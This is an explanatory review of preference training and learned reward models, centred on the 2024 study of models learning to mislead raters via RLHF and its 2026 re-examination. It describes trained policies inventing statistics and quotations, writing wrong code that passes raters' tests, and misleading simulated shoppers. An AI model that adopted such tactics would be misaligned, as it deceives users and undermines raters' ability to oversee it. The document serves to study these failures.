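# Repeated Preference Training and Learned Reward Models: Why Laboratory and Production Systems May Differ in How Much They Fool Human Raters

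## How a model is trained on human preferences, once or over many rounds

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its responses. People compare pairs of responses, a second model learns to predict which one they prefer, and the language model learns to produce responses that the second model scores highly. The method became standard for chatbots because nobody can write a formula for a good answer to an open question, but most people can tell which of two answers looks better to them.

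A response can look better to a rater without being better, so training on approval may teach a model to win approval for responses that are wrong or worse. The model doesn't have to intend this behavior, called rater-fooling, for training to reward and reinforce it. Most experiments on rater-fooling train a small model once, for a short time. Companies repeat the training over months, with new judgments each time, on models that are often at least ten times larger.

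### One round

The language model being trained is called the policy. Before preference training, developers fine-tune it on example conversations so that it answers questions instead of just continuing text. Each round of preference training then has three steps. Meta's report on its second family of open models, *Llama 2* (2023), describes each step in unusual detail.

First, a rater (a person who judges model outputs, at Meta a paid annotator) writes a prompt, reads two responses and must choose one. Meta drew the two responses from different variants of the model and varied the randomness of the sampling, so that the responses would differ meaningfully. The rater also marked how strong the preference was, on four levels from "significantly better" down to "negligibly better" or unsure. The prompt, the two responses and the label make up a preference pair. The label is only relative, because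 both responses may be wrong, as Lambert points out in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook on RLHF. In that case, the label marks the less bad one.

Next, developers fit a reward model. This is usually a copy of a language model whose last layer outputs a single number instead of a prediction of the next word. Given a prompt $x$ and a response $y$, it returns a score $r(x,y)$. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952, turns two scores into the probability that a rater prefers response $y_c$ to response $y_r$:

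$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r))}}$$

If one response scores 2 and the other scores 1, the formula gives a 73% chance that the rater picks the higher-scoring response. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the scores to minimize a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the formula gave to the rater's actual choice. If the rater picked the response that scored 2, the penalty is 0.31. If the rater picked the other one, the penalty is 1.31, and the update pulls the two scores toward each other. Because the formula uses only the gap between scores, adding ten points to every score would change nothing. A high score therefore means that raters would probably prefer the response to others of the kind they saw, not that the response is correct.

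The last step optimizes the policy. The policy writes responses to a stock of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Left alone, this process tends to push the policy toward strange text that happens to score well, so developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting policy $\pi_0$:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

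The second term is the KL penalty. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the KL distance, is the average of $\log \pi(y\mid x)-\log\pi_0(y\mid x)$ over the policy's own responses, measured in nats, and $\beta$ is the penalty's weight. Meta used a $\beta$ of 0.01 for its 7- and 13-billion-parameter models and 0.005 for the 34- and 70-billion-parameter ones. At 0.01, an increase of 20 nats in KL distance subtracts 0.2 points from the reward, so training favors the change if it raises the reward model's score by more than that. Meta ran 200 to 400 optimization steps with 512 responses per step, so the reward model scored roughly 100,000 to 200,000 responses in a run, without a human rater checking them.

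Developers can carry out this step in other ways. In rejection sampling, the policy generates several responses to each prompt, the reward model selects the best, and developers train the policy on those responses. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy directly on preference pairs, without separate scoring, by raising the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta's engineers combined the two methods. They found that DPO needed less computation and performed better than the reinforcement learning algorithm they tried, but they still used a reward model to select the best of 10 to 30 samples per prompt.

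### Two gaps between the score and the truth

The procedure puts two approximations between the score and a good answer. Write $r$ for the reward model's score, $h$ for how much raters would approve of a response if they judged it, and $t$ for how correct or useful it really is, all on one scale. Then

$$r-t=(r-h)+(h-t)$$

The term $r-h$ is reward-model error, which occurs when the reward model gives a high score to a response that raters would not approve. For example, suppose longer answers often won in the preference pairs because they were more complete, and the reward model learned to reward length itself. The policy may then learn to answer a question about how long to boil an egg with eight paragraphs on the history of eggs. The reward model would score this response highly, but any rater who saw it would reject it.

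The term $h-t$ is rater error, which means that raters approve something wrong or unwanted. For example, a user might ask whether grapefruit juice is safe with simvastatin, a cholesterol drug, and the policy might answer with a fluent, confident yes. The right answer is no, but a rater who knows no pharmacology and has two minutes may prefer the confident answer to a correct but hesitant one. A reward model that predicted raters perfectly would then also score the wrong answer higher.

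A policy can therefore exploit reward-model error without fooling anyone, since no person needs to have seen the response. Raters are fooled only in the grapefruit case. Experiments often report both problems together as "reward hacking", and the term fits both, but detecting them requires different evidence. Meta's *Llama 2* paper describes reward hacking as high scores from the reward model with low scores from human evaluation. That pattern reveals the egg problem but not the grapefruit problem, where the human scores are high too. Detecting the grapefruit problem requires someone who knows the correct answer independently of the raters.

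Both gaps are wide in practice. On held-out comparisons, Meta's reward model for helpfulness agreed with the rater 63.2% of the time on average. Agreement was 80.7% when the rater called one response significantly better and 54.7%, barely above chance, when the rater saw almost no difference. Some of the shortfall arises because raters disagree with one another. When three raters judged the same comparisons in Meta's helpfulness evaluation, their agreement was between 0.37 and 0.55 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Such disagreement is mostly noise, which averages out over a million labels, but systematic mistakes remain. Lambert's *Over Optimization* lists several ways a reward model can fail to fit or generalize from its data. His chapter on preference data puts sycophancy, a model's habit of agreeing with and flattering the user, in a different category, as a reflection of issues within people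 themselves.

### What changes when the round repeats

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the three steps and notes that developers of production systems rarely run them only once, but keep updating the preference data, evaluation prompts and reward models. The usual reason is that a reward model is reliable only on responses like those it was trained on, and optimization changes the responses. Meta found that a reward model's accuracy can degrade quickly on a newer policy's output, so it collected comparisons on the latest models before each new round. Training over several rounds, each with new labels on responses from a recent policy, is called iterated online training.

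Repeated rounds of training should correct the padding but not the grapefruit error. Once the policy starts padding its answers about eggs, the padding appears in the next batch of comparisons, raters mark it down, and the next reward model learns to score it lower. The grapefruit answer appears again too, but raters still approve it. According to Meta's account of Llama 3, the company had annotators write more complex prompts as the model improved after each round, to target areas where it still lagged. That makes sense for improving capability, but it also gives raters harder material to judge.

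Pipelines also differ in what they carry from one round to the next. For Llama 2, each new version started again from the base model, and what earlier versions had learned carried over only through the preference pairs and the best sampled responses. According to the *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024), NVIDIA instead started each of the last three iterations of its 340-billion-parameter model from the previous iteration's weights and measured KL distance from those weights. A KL penalty whose reference point resets each iteration limits how far the model moves in that iteration but not how far it moves in total, which leaves more room for a habit to build up.

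A published count of training rounds does not always show how often a model was trained on new human judgments. Anthropic tried repeated training on fresh labels in a 2022 experiment, before either Llama 2 or Llama 3. Meta then trained five successive RLHF versions of Llama 2 on weekly batches of labels, about 1.4 million comparisons in all. The first four versions used only rejection sampling, and the fifth added reinforcement learning. Llama 3 went through six rounds, with new preference annotations in each. Its reward model learned from all the pairs collected so far, while DPO used mainly the newest batches. Interconnects, Lambert's newsletter, lists Nemotron-4 beside the two Llama models with four rounds. Nemotron-4 did go through four optimization stages, one of DPO and three of a variant that also uses the size of the reward gap, but these repeated the optimization without new human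 judgments to correct it. NVIDIA used about 10,000 human-annotated preference examples in total and generated more than 98% of its fine-tuning data synthetically, ranking responses by known answers, by an AI judge or by the reward model itself. Nearly all the gain from the last three stages on a test of instruction following came in the first of them, which raised the score from 61.7% to 78.2%. The second raised it to 79.9%, and the third left it unchanged.

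Interconnects suggests that teams work in rounds largely for practical reasons: annotation companies deliver data in batches, and small runs show early whether a project is on track. Lambert's textbook describes contracts of around six weeks with weekly deliveries, which teams must schedule well ahead. Teams sometimes keep collecting comparisons from a model they have already lost confidence in, so even production labels are not always up to date.

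### How much human preference is left in 2025 and 2026

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind Meta's social chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, the highest count among recent reports. The versions span January 2024 to April 2025, and the main reward throughout was the preferences of trained annotators. The paper is the clearest public record of many-round preference training at scale, but the aim was engaging conversation, where "wrong" has no clear meaning.

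Developers of general assistants have moved much of their training to verifiable and rubric rewards. With verifiable rewards, a program checks the response against a known answer or runs it through tests. With rubric rewards, as *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) explains, an AI judge grades the response on a list of explicit criteria and combines the grades into one score. NVIDIA's reports show this shift. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) places RLHF after reinforcement learning in many task environments. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) calls training on verifiable rewards, across 21 environments, the primary stage, with a separate RLHF stage at the end. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) puts chat and safety in the same verifiable-reward stage as mathematics and code. The company's most recent pipeline, in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), follows a similar sequence for the larger of its two models,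 which is fine-tuned on examples, then trained on verifiable rewards, and then uses specialist teacher models to train a single student.

However, the stage names overstate the change. In Nemotron 3 Super, a reward model trained on human preferences supplied scores throughout the "verifiable" stage as well as in the final one. It started from a 235-billion-parameter model and was trained on two existing preference datasets plus some newer comparisons. Meanwhile, the term RLHF has come to include training that uses no new human labels. In *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, it means optimization against an 8-billion-parameter reward model published by another group.

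*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that DeepSeek dropped conventional reward models and now has the policy itself grade responses to hard-to-check tasks, training it to answer and to grade at the same time with only a minimal set of human annotations. *GLM-5* (2026) describes a mix of fixed rules and two kinds of learned reward model, with answers by human experts added as anchors for style. People outside the companies cannot quantify how much each source of feedback contributes. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) found rubric-like criteria, often only partly documented, in the reports on Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4, and Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown.

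The problem remains even with fewer human labels. When a program can check the answer, rater mistakes don't affect the reward. For other tasks, an AI judge replaces the rater, but it makes its own mistakes and may repeat some that people make. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that under weak AI graders, the training reward kept rising while the score from a reference panel leveled off. This is the same as the egg problem, but with a different grader. Human preferences now matter most for open-ended requests, where raters have the most trouble checking answers.

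### The laboratory and the production pipeline

Some laboratory studies repeat preference training over more than one round. *RLHF Workflow* (2024) gives an open recipe for doing this with an 8-billion-parameter model. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) runs three rounds on a 3-billion-parameter policy, with a 13-billion-parameter reward model in place of human raters. The reward model's score also serves as the gold reward, the score that the experiment treats as the truth. This saves a lot of money, but it sets rater error to zero because the same model supplies both the ratings and the truth. The experimenters flip some labels at random to imitate human noise. However, random flips don't favor any particular kind of wrong answer, so the policy can't learn to exploit them. Studies with real human raters, such as a 2024 experiment on whether training makes wrong answers more convincing, can measure how much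 a model fools its raters, but they usually train only once.

| | Typical laboratory study | Production pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Number of rounds | Usually one; three in *TPMM-DPO* | Five for Llama 2, six for Llama 3, 15 versions in Nie and colleagues |
| Source and freshness of labels | A fixed public dataset, or a gold reward model that labels new responses | Paid annotators who compare responses from recent models, in weekly batches for Llama 2; more AI graders since 2025 |
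| Reward model size | Around 13 billion parameters or fewer | 70 billion in Nie and colleagues; built from a 235-billion model in *Nemotron 3 Super* |
| Policy size | 3 to 8 billion | 70 billion in Nie and colleagues, 405 billion for the largest Llama 3 |
| Length of optimization | One pass over 12,000 examples per round in *TPMM-DPO* | 200 to 400 reinforcement learning steps of 512 responses in *Llama 2*, for the last version only, on top of rejection sampling |
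| Checks before release | Score on held-out prompts (1,000 in *TPMM-DPO*) | Benchmarks, side-by-side human comparison, attempts to provoke unsafe output, and week-long trials on live users in Nie and colleagues |

Each row of the table lists a difference between the experiment and the product, and it is seldom obvious whether that difference makes laboratory results overstate or understate how much production systems fool raters. Fresh labels may remove tricks that a single run leaves in place, so laboratory results would overstate the problem. But more rounds also give a policy more chances to keep behavior that raters fail to notice, which would make those results understate it. A larger reward model may predict raters better and so reproduce their mistakes more closely, while a larger policy may make fewer mistakes or make them more convincing.

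## The 2024 experiment on misleading raters and its failed replication

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether models learn to fool human raters, using an independent answer key to check the raters' judgments. They paid raters to judge outputs from 7-billion-parameter models before and after RLHF, and found that the raters accepted far more of the wrong outputs after training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, later found serious problems in the training code. When they fixed those problems and reran one part of the experiment, the model learned to answer correctly instead.

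### Tasks, rewards and raters

For the reading task, Wen and colleagues used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages averaging about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). They cut each question down to two choices, the right answer and the most tempting wrong one. The policy had to pick one and argue for it. Groups of three to five people with no time limit supplied the answer key. For the programming task, they used APPS, a collection of algorithmic problems. A program counted as correct only if it passed all of the problem's unit tests, which averaged 34 per problem. Each test runs the program on one input and checks the output.

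The experiment used three training rewards. The first was a reward model specific to QuALITY, trained on 8,525 human judgments of answers and arguments from an earlier experiment on AI debate. The second was a general reward model trained on 38,716 preference pairs from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers. The third was for programming, where there were too few human judgments to train a reward model, so the researchers wrote a rule that gave a program 1 if it passed the problem's two easiest tests and 0 otherwise.

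The researchers designed the rule to imitate human raters. In a pilot study, raters mostly checked a program by writing simple tests for it, 2.4 on average. The rule's verdicts correlated with the raters' judgments at 0.59, close to the correlation of 0.63 between raters. True correctness correlated with the raters' judgments at only 0.49.

The policies started from two open models, Llama-2-7B for reading and Deepseek-Coder-7B for programming. The reading model was fine-tuned on a few hundred arguments and the programming model on about 2,100 programs. Each fine-tuned model then went through one run of proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF, against each reward.

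The reading task had 35 raters from the freelancing site Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students. The programming task had 10 students of computer science or electronic engineering. Wen and colleagues had hired more people, but after a practice phase they dropped those who were careless or agreed blindly with the model's arguments, so the remaining raters were probably harder to fool than the full group. For each dataset, the raters judged outputs on 250 questions without knowing which policy had produced them, and nobody saw the same question twice. They rated their confidence that the output was correct on a five-step scale, where anything above 50% counted as approval, and they earned more money for correct judgments.

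Readers had three minutes per question, and programmers had ten, which gave them time to run their own tests. The readers had the passage in front of them, but reading 5,000 tokens takes most people about 15 minutes, so they only had time to look for a quotation or skim a few paragraphs.

### What the raters accepted before and after training

Raters approved of more outputs after training in all three settings, but correctness hardly changed. The table combines the figures that Wen and colleagues report.

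| | Reading, task-specific reward model | Reading, general reward model | Programming, two-test rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Change in correctness | Little change | −1.8 points | Little change |
| Raters' error rate | 42.9% to 58.5% | 40.8% to 48.2% | 31.3% to 45.7% |
| False positive rate | 41.0% to 65.1% | 46.7% to 70.2% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

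The error rate is the share of all outputs that raters misjudged in either direction. Guessing between two answers gives an error rate of 50%, so raters did worse than chance on outputs from the policy trained on the task-specific reward. They had not done much better than chance before the policy was trained.

The figures for the general reward model show where the extra approval went. Let $A$ be the share of outputs that raters approved, $C$ the share that were correct and $E$ the share that raters misjudged. Let $W$ be the share that were wrong and approved anyway. Misjudged outputs are either wrong and approved, which is $W$, or correct and rejected, which is $C-(A-W)$. Adding these two and solving for $W$ gives

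$$W=\frac{A+E-C}{2}$$

Approval rose by 9.4 points and the error rate by 7.4, while correctness fell by 1.8, so $W$ rose by 9.3 points. Nearly all of the net increase in approval went to wrong answers. In programming, where correctness also changed little, the same formula gives a rise in $W$ of about 14 points.

The false positive rate can rise after training even if the policy is no more persuasive, because the policy may now be wrong on different questions that are harder to check. Wen and colleagues therefore computed the rate only on questions where the policy was wrong both before and after training. The reading task had only one wrong choice per question, so both outputs defended the same one, and the rise of about 24 points must come from the arguments. The sampling was roughly balanced between right and wrong outputs, which leaves about 100 questions in this subset.

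Several checks make a fluke among the raters less likely. The error rate rose for 71% of raters with the task-specific reward model, for 76% with the general one and for 90% in programming. The average increase per rater was statistically significant in each case, though barely in programming ($p=0.049$, with ten raters). Lower effort doesn't explain the increase either. Readers used their full three minutes for both policies, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained policy's code (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for it.

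The researchers also trained policies directly on true correctness, again with PPO, and had raters judge 160 of the 250 questions. Correctness improved, and the false positive rate rose much less than it had with the imperfect rewards. So whether PPO makes a policy misleading depends on the reward. On the reading task, the arguments from this run were generally unconvincing because the reward didn't depend on them, and raters often marked themselves unsure.

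### How wrong outputs won approval

The reading policy invented evidence both before and after training. Raters often found the earlier inventions nonsensical or irrelevant, but the later ones were more convincing. In one example, about how redirecting funds to open-access journals would affect publishers, the trained policy made up statistics to support the wrong answer, and a rater cited them as the reason for agreeing. The trained policy also picked real fragments of the passage that seemed to support a wrong choice, which a rater could look up and find. Its arguments were also more consistent, whereas the untrained policy sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which was easy to catch.

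In programming, the trained policy's wrong programs often passed all of the three to five tests that a rater wrote, even though those tests had not been used in training. Wrong programs from the untrained policy typically failed the rater's first test. One of the trained policy's programs fooled its rater while passing 26.8% of the problem's own tests, whereas the untrained policy's program for that problem passed 58.3%. The trained policy's wrong programs also had fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow, so raters stopped trying to follow the logic and relied on their tests. These programs also contained fewer of the mistakes that raters look for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

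The policy didn't need any knowledge of the raters to reach this result. The training rule rewarded programs that pass easy tests, and a person with ten minutes tends to write easy tests. The reward model and the raters made similar errors here, so exploiting the reward model's errors also exploited the raters'.

Wen and colleagues tried to detect the incorrect programs with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. Such probes had detected flawed code almost perfectly in a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write it. The probe did about as well as guessing on the RLHF policy.

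### What the re-examination found in the code

Chandna and colleagues had planned to build on the experiment, using AI feedback instead of human feedback. They first reran the reading task with the general reward model and no human raters. As in the original experiment, the reward rose and accuracy fell slightly. But the trained policy gave the same letter about 98% of the time, A in some runs and B in others. The fine-tuned model that came with the original code already chose B in 88.5% of cases before any reinforcement learning, which the original team hadn't known.

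The cause was in the code, which cut every passage to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length, before passing it to the policy. Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, whether each shortened passage still had enough information to answer the question, and it judged that about 86 to 88% did not. GPT-4o is an imperfect judge of this, but it answered 92 to 95% of the questions correctly when given the full passage, so the estimate is unlikely to be far off.

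The reward models had even less information. They scored the policy's answer and argument without any of the passage, so they could not distinguish an invented quotation from a real one. The task-specific reward model was also trained on its 8,525 judgments without the passages. Because the policy usually could not determine the right answer and the reward model could not recognize it, training could mainly improve how plausible the argument sounded.

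The reading-comprehension model received only a tenth of the text, which changes the explanation for the human results but doesn't cancel them. The raters had the passage, and they did accept more wrong answers. Wen and colleagues had presented their pipeline as standard practice with innocuous rewards, in contrast to earlier studies that set out to produce misleading models. But a developer who found this flaw would normally fix it and start again.

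Chandna and colleagues object that the paper doesn't mention any of this. A table in its appendix does leave the passage out of the task-specific reward model's inputs, but it also leaves the passage out of the policy's inputs, even though the policy received part of it. A reader therefore couldn't have worked out what happened.

The programming task had a milder version of the problem. The experiment's code truncated roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited the policy's programs to 384 tokens. A tight limit may favor dense code, which could account for some of the loss of readability. The critics did not expect it to explain most of the programming effect.

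### The corrected run and the ablation

In their corrected run, Chandna and colleagues gave the full passage to both the policy and the reward model. Llama 2's context window is limited to 4,096 tokens, so they switched to Llama-3.1-8B. They also wrote a new prompt for the reward model and had the policy reason before answering, whereas the original experiment had it answer first and then justify the answer. Reward and accuracy both rose over the run, with accuracy going from 49% to 72%. In the original experiment, accuracy had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

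Besides supplying the missing passage, the new prompt told the reward model to judge whether the answer was correct. It also explained that quotations matching the passage word for word carried one tag and all others a different one. This made it easy to penalize invented quotations, the trained policy's most effective tactic in the original experiment. Few production raters get that kind of help, so the corrected run may have made accurate judgment easier than it is in ordinary practice, just as the original made it harder.

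Because the run changed several things at once, Chandna and colleagues added an ablation, a run that undoes one change to measure its effect. They kept the new model and prompts but shortened the passages again and hid them from the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to the 50% expected from guessing, but they found no reward hacking, which they defined as training reward rising while accuracy falls.

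Missing context was therefore not enough to cause reward hacking. Something about Llama 2 or the old prompts must have contributed, and the critics didn't test them separately. It's also unclear whether missing context was necessary, because nobody ran the original model and prompts with more of the passage. The critics' summary attributes the reward hacking entirely to missing context, which their ablation doesn't support. The ablation does show that context explains most of the gain in accuracy, since the run at chance and the run that reached 72% differed only in context.

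The critics' definition of reward hacking also misses some cases. In the original experiment, accuracy fell by less than two points, and the harm showed up almost entirely in what raters accepted. A policy whose accuracy stays at chance while its arguments get more persuasive would pass the critics' test but fool more people. Ruling out that possibility in the ablation would have required raters.

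### The reply from the original team

According to Chandna and colleagues, Wen and colleagues called the flaws in the reward models an intrinsic part of the design, not bugs. They described the work as a model organism, meaning a model built to show a particular failure so that researchers can study it. They had not prompted the policy to deceive anyone, fine-tuned it on deceptive examples, or explicitly rewarded deception. They argued that a flawed reward doesn't make the resulting behavior intentional, because many ordinary rewards are flawed.

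They defended the truncation on the grounds that popular training software commonly shortens inputs. The leading companies may have the computing power to train on long texts, but many others don't. They also argued that a person with limited time can't check a long document for every answer, so a reward model that judges without the passage is a fair imitation of that person. Earlier research on supervising AI had also used judges who couldn't see the text.

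The argument about limited time has some merit. The experiment's raters had the passage but couldn't read it in three minutes, and paid annotators often judge answers about documents they have only skimmed. But a rater who skims can still catch some invented quotations, which a reward model without the text can't do. In the earlier debate research, judges without the text had other help, such as a tool that verified quotations.

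Shortening the policy's own input is harder to defend. Preference training normally involves a weak judge, but a policy that can't find the answer can't earn more reward by being honest. In production the policy usually has the document, and answering correctly is often the easiest way to convince the judge. The reply also fits poorly with the paper, which describes the behavior as emerging naturally from standard training and doesn't mention that the passages were shortened. The original team conceded that people could reasonably disagree about where to draw the line between intended and unintended deception.

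### What the critics did not test

Chandna and colleagues re-examined only one of the three settings. They didn't rerun the task-specific reward model, although they saw no reason to think it would be free of the same problems, and they didn't train a corrected programming policy. Each corrected reading run took about three days on eight high-end GPUs, and they had an academic budget.

The replicators also didn't repeat the human study. They reason that a policy has to exploit the reward model before it can exploit people, so a run without reward hacking should not mislead raters much. That is plausible, but a policy can become more accurate and more persuasive at the same time. Nobody has measured the false positive rate in the corrected run, but suppose it had still climbed from 46.7% to 70.2%. Before training, 51 answers in 100 were wrong, and raters would accept about 24 of those. After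 training, 28 would be wrong, and raters would accept about 20. Raters would accept slightly fewer wrong answers in total, but each remaining error would be much harder to catch.

The programming result is now the stronger half of the original paper. The policy could read most of the problems in full, and its reward was deliberately weak in a way that resembled how the raters worked. But the evidence is thinner, with only ten raters and a result close to the threshold of significance. The experiment also used a fixed two-test rule, whereas companies that train models to write code can usually run many more tests.

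Chandna and colleagues accept that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and they note that this has happened in production with feedback from users, which differs from the judgments of paid annotators. But they object that the 2024 numbers are weak evidence of how large the effect is in a normal pipeline, and they are right about the reading task.

### Other experiments with real people

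No later experiment has the same design, which used known correct answers and collected human judgments from before and after ordinary RLHF. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (November 2026), Naboulsi still described the 2024 paper as the closest prior result to his own. His study compares released models at different stages of training and finds that invented citations rise from 4.8% to 56.7% after post-training. It has no human raters, and he doesn't claim to have shown that the reward caused the rise. Other recent studies involve people, but each lacks some part of the original design.

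Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, come closest to answering the objection about missing context. They trained Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B as advisers, for example to shoppers choosing among three products. The policy always saw a table of each product's features, which the customer didn't see. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model played the customer and supplied about 10,000 preference pairs for training. During training, the simulated customers' satisfaction rose while their purchases got worse, until the average outcome was worse than buying nothing. One trained policy described two products as having the 8K resolution that the customer wanted, though neither had it. The policy misled customers despite having the facts, because they rated the conversation before finding out what the product was like. When the rater saw a simulated outcome of the purchase first, the decline went away.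 Real people took part only in a test of the finished models, and the models trained with simulated outcomes served them better.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar pattern. After RLHF, more than 80% of responses received the top satisfaction rating, and four kinds of misleading language became more common on a shopping benchmark.

Persuasion studies have many more participants, but they train models to persuade on purpose. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) recruited 76,977 British adults to discuss political issues with language models. They trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind, then used it to pick the best of at least 12 candidate replies at each turn, without training the language model on its scores. With Llama models of 8 and 405 billion parameters,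 this moved opinions by a further 2.3 percentage points on average, while supervised fine-tuning on successful conversations added almost nothing. Across the study, the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, found nearly the reverse with 835 participants. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model first on conspiracy texts, which made it willing to follow persuasive instructions, then on persuasive arguments, and finally on preference pairs, using a method related to DPO. Fine-tuning on arguments increased attitude change by 0.30 standard deviations over the conspiracy stage. Preference optimization added 0.03, indistinguishable from zero. The pairs came from an existing dataset of arguments, so none of the preference labels applied to the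 model's own writing, whereas the reward model in the British study scored the policy's own candidate replies. That might explain the different results, but the studies also differed in format, since one used live conversations and the other had people read short texts. Neither study tested whether participants could tell correct answers from wrong ones.

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) tested the persuasiveness of an existing model, without training a new one. People took a quiz for money while either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a paid human tried to talk them into a particular answer. Claude was more persuasive than the humans whether the answer was right or wrong, and quiz takers' accuracy fell when it argued for wrong answers. So a released model can mislead people when someone instructs it to. The experiment can't show how much of that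 ability came from preference training, because it included no earlier version of the model for comparison.

### One round, with no fresh labels

Wen and colleagues trained against rewards fixed in advance. The two reward models were based on human judgments of other models' outputs or of arguments written by people, and neither was updated as the policy changed. The raters' verdicts on the trained policy were used only to report results. The experiment therefore measures how much a policy misleads raters after one run, and it can't show whether later rounds of preference training would have removed or strengthened the behavior.

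The experiment's details give reasons to expect either outcome. If the researchers had used their raters' verdicts as labels for a second round, they would have been training on judgments that accepted 65 to 70% of the wrong reading answers in the subset they compared. The next reward model would have learned to give high scores to well-made false arguments. But if raters had been given more time per question, they might have caught the invented quotations and marked them down. Even then, a reward model that couldn't see the passage could not have distinguished invented quotations from real ones, and might have learned to give all quotations lower scores.

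The raters might also have changed. In the quiz experiment, Claude became less persuasive to people as they interacted with it repeatedly, and annotators who judge one family of models for months may similarly learn its patterns. But even an experienced rater who sees one answer at a time can't notice problems like the policy choosing A in 98% of cases, whereas a developer who counts the answers between rounds would.

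## What fresh preference labels correct when training is repeated

Optimization moves a policy away from the responses that its reward model learned from. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, points out that the new responses may be rare or absent in the original preference data. Fresh labels add raters' judgments of these responses, so the next reward model learns to give lower scores for the faults that raters noticed.

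Experiments with several rounds of training support this account, and the gains are often large. But most use simulated raters, so they measure only how well repetition removes reward-model error.

### How a new batch changes the scores

*Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (Ye, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) uses Anthropic's 2022 experiment to illustrate how far policies move from their starting point. On average, the trained policy's probability for a response was more than $e^{25}$ (about 72 billion) times the starting policy's. A reward model can score wording it hasn't seen by generalizing from similar responses, but when the policy has moved this far, the reward model may have very little to generalize from.

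*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) argues that standard RLHF may miss the best policy even with unlimited labels on the starting policy's responses. Its method adjusts the reward model to the current policy without new labels and reaches a higher final reward than standard PPO. So old labels contain more information than ordinary training extracts, but they can't contain raters' opinions of a habit that no old response had.

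Suppose the first batch of labels has 100 pairs in which one response is clearly longer, and raters chose the longer one 88 times because it was more complete. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the score gap that best fits a winning share $p$ is $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, so a reward model that measures only length scores the longer response 2 points higher. The policy then learns to pad its responses. In the next batch, raters compare 100 padded responses with plain ones and choose the plain one 80 times. Fitted to these pairs alone, the reward model would score the longer response 1.4 points lower.

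Fresh labels from the same raters, working under the same conditions, would not correct the reward model's preference for the confident wrong answer about grapefruit juice. If raters prefer such answers to hesitant correct ones 70 times in 100, the best-fitting reward gap is 0.85 points in favor of the wrong answer. Each new batch will give about the same gap, so more labels only make the estimate more precise.

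*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) reports the first kind of correction in a related setting, where the reward is trained to distinguish the policy's responses from example responses instead of being trained on preference pairs. When the experimenters froze the reward of a 3-billion-parameter model, the average response grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens. When they kept refitting the reward to the policy's recent responses, extra length no longer raised the reward. The policy scored 85.8% against a standard instruction-tuned model with the refitted reward and 58.1% with the frozen one. Excess length is easy to detect by comparison with the examples, because they stay the same length while the policy's responses grow. With preference pairs, it is detectable only if one of the two responses is shorter.

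### Five weeks of updates at Anthropic

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) introduced iterated online training to fix a weakness the team had measured in its reward models. Bai and colleagues split their preference pairs in half, trained one reward model on each half, and optimized a policy against the first while also scoring it with the second. The two scores agreed for roughly the first 150,000 training samples, after which the first model gave higher scores than the second. Bai and colleagues attributed the gap to having too little data on high-scoring responses. The test probably understates the problem, since both reward models learned from the same raters and may share mistakes.

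As a remedy, the researchers trained the best policy they could and put it into the chat interface where raters chose between two responses at each turn. They mixed the new comparisons with all the earlier ones, trained a new reward model on the mixture, trained a new policy against it, and then repeated the process. In each round, they retrained the models from the start instead of continuing from the last version. Most of the data came from models with 52 billion parameters. The first 44,000 helpfulness comparisons came from a model without RLHF, and another 52,000 came from rejection sampling. The online phase added 22,000 over about five weeks, with new policies roughly every week.

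Optimization makes a policy's responses more alike, so raters have fewer differences to compare. The team therefore deployed several snapshots at once, taken from different rounds and different points in training.

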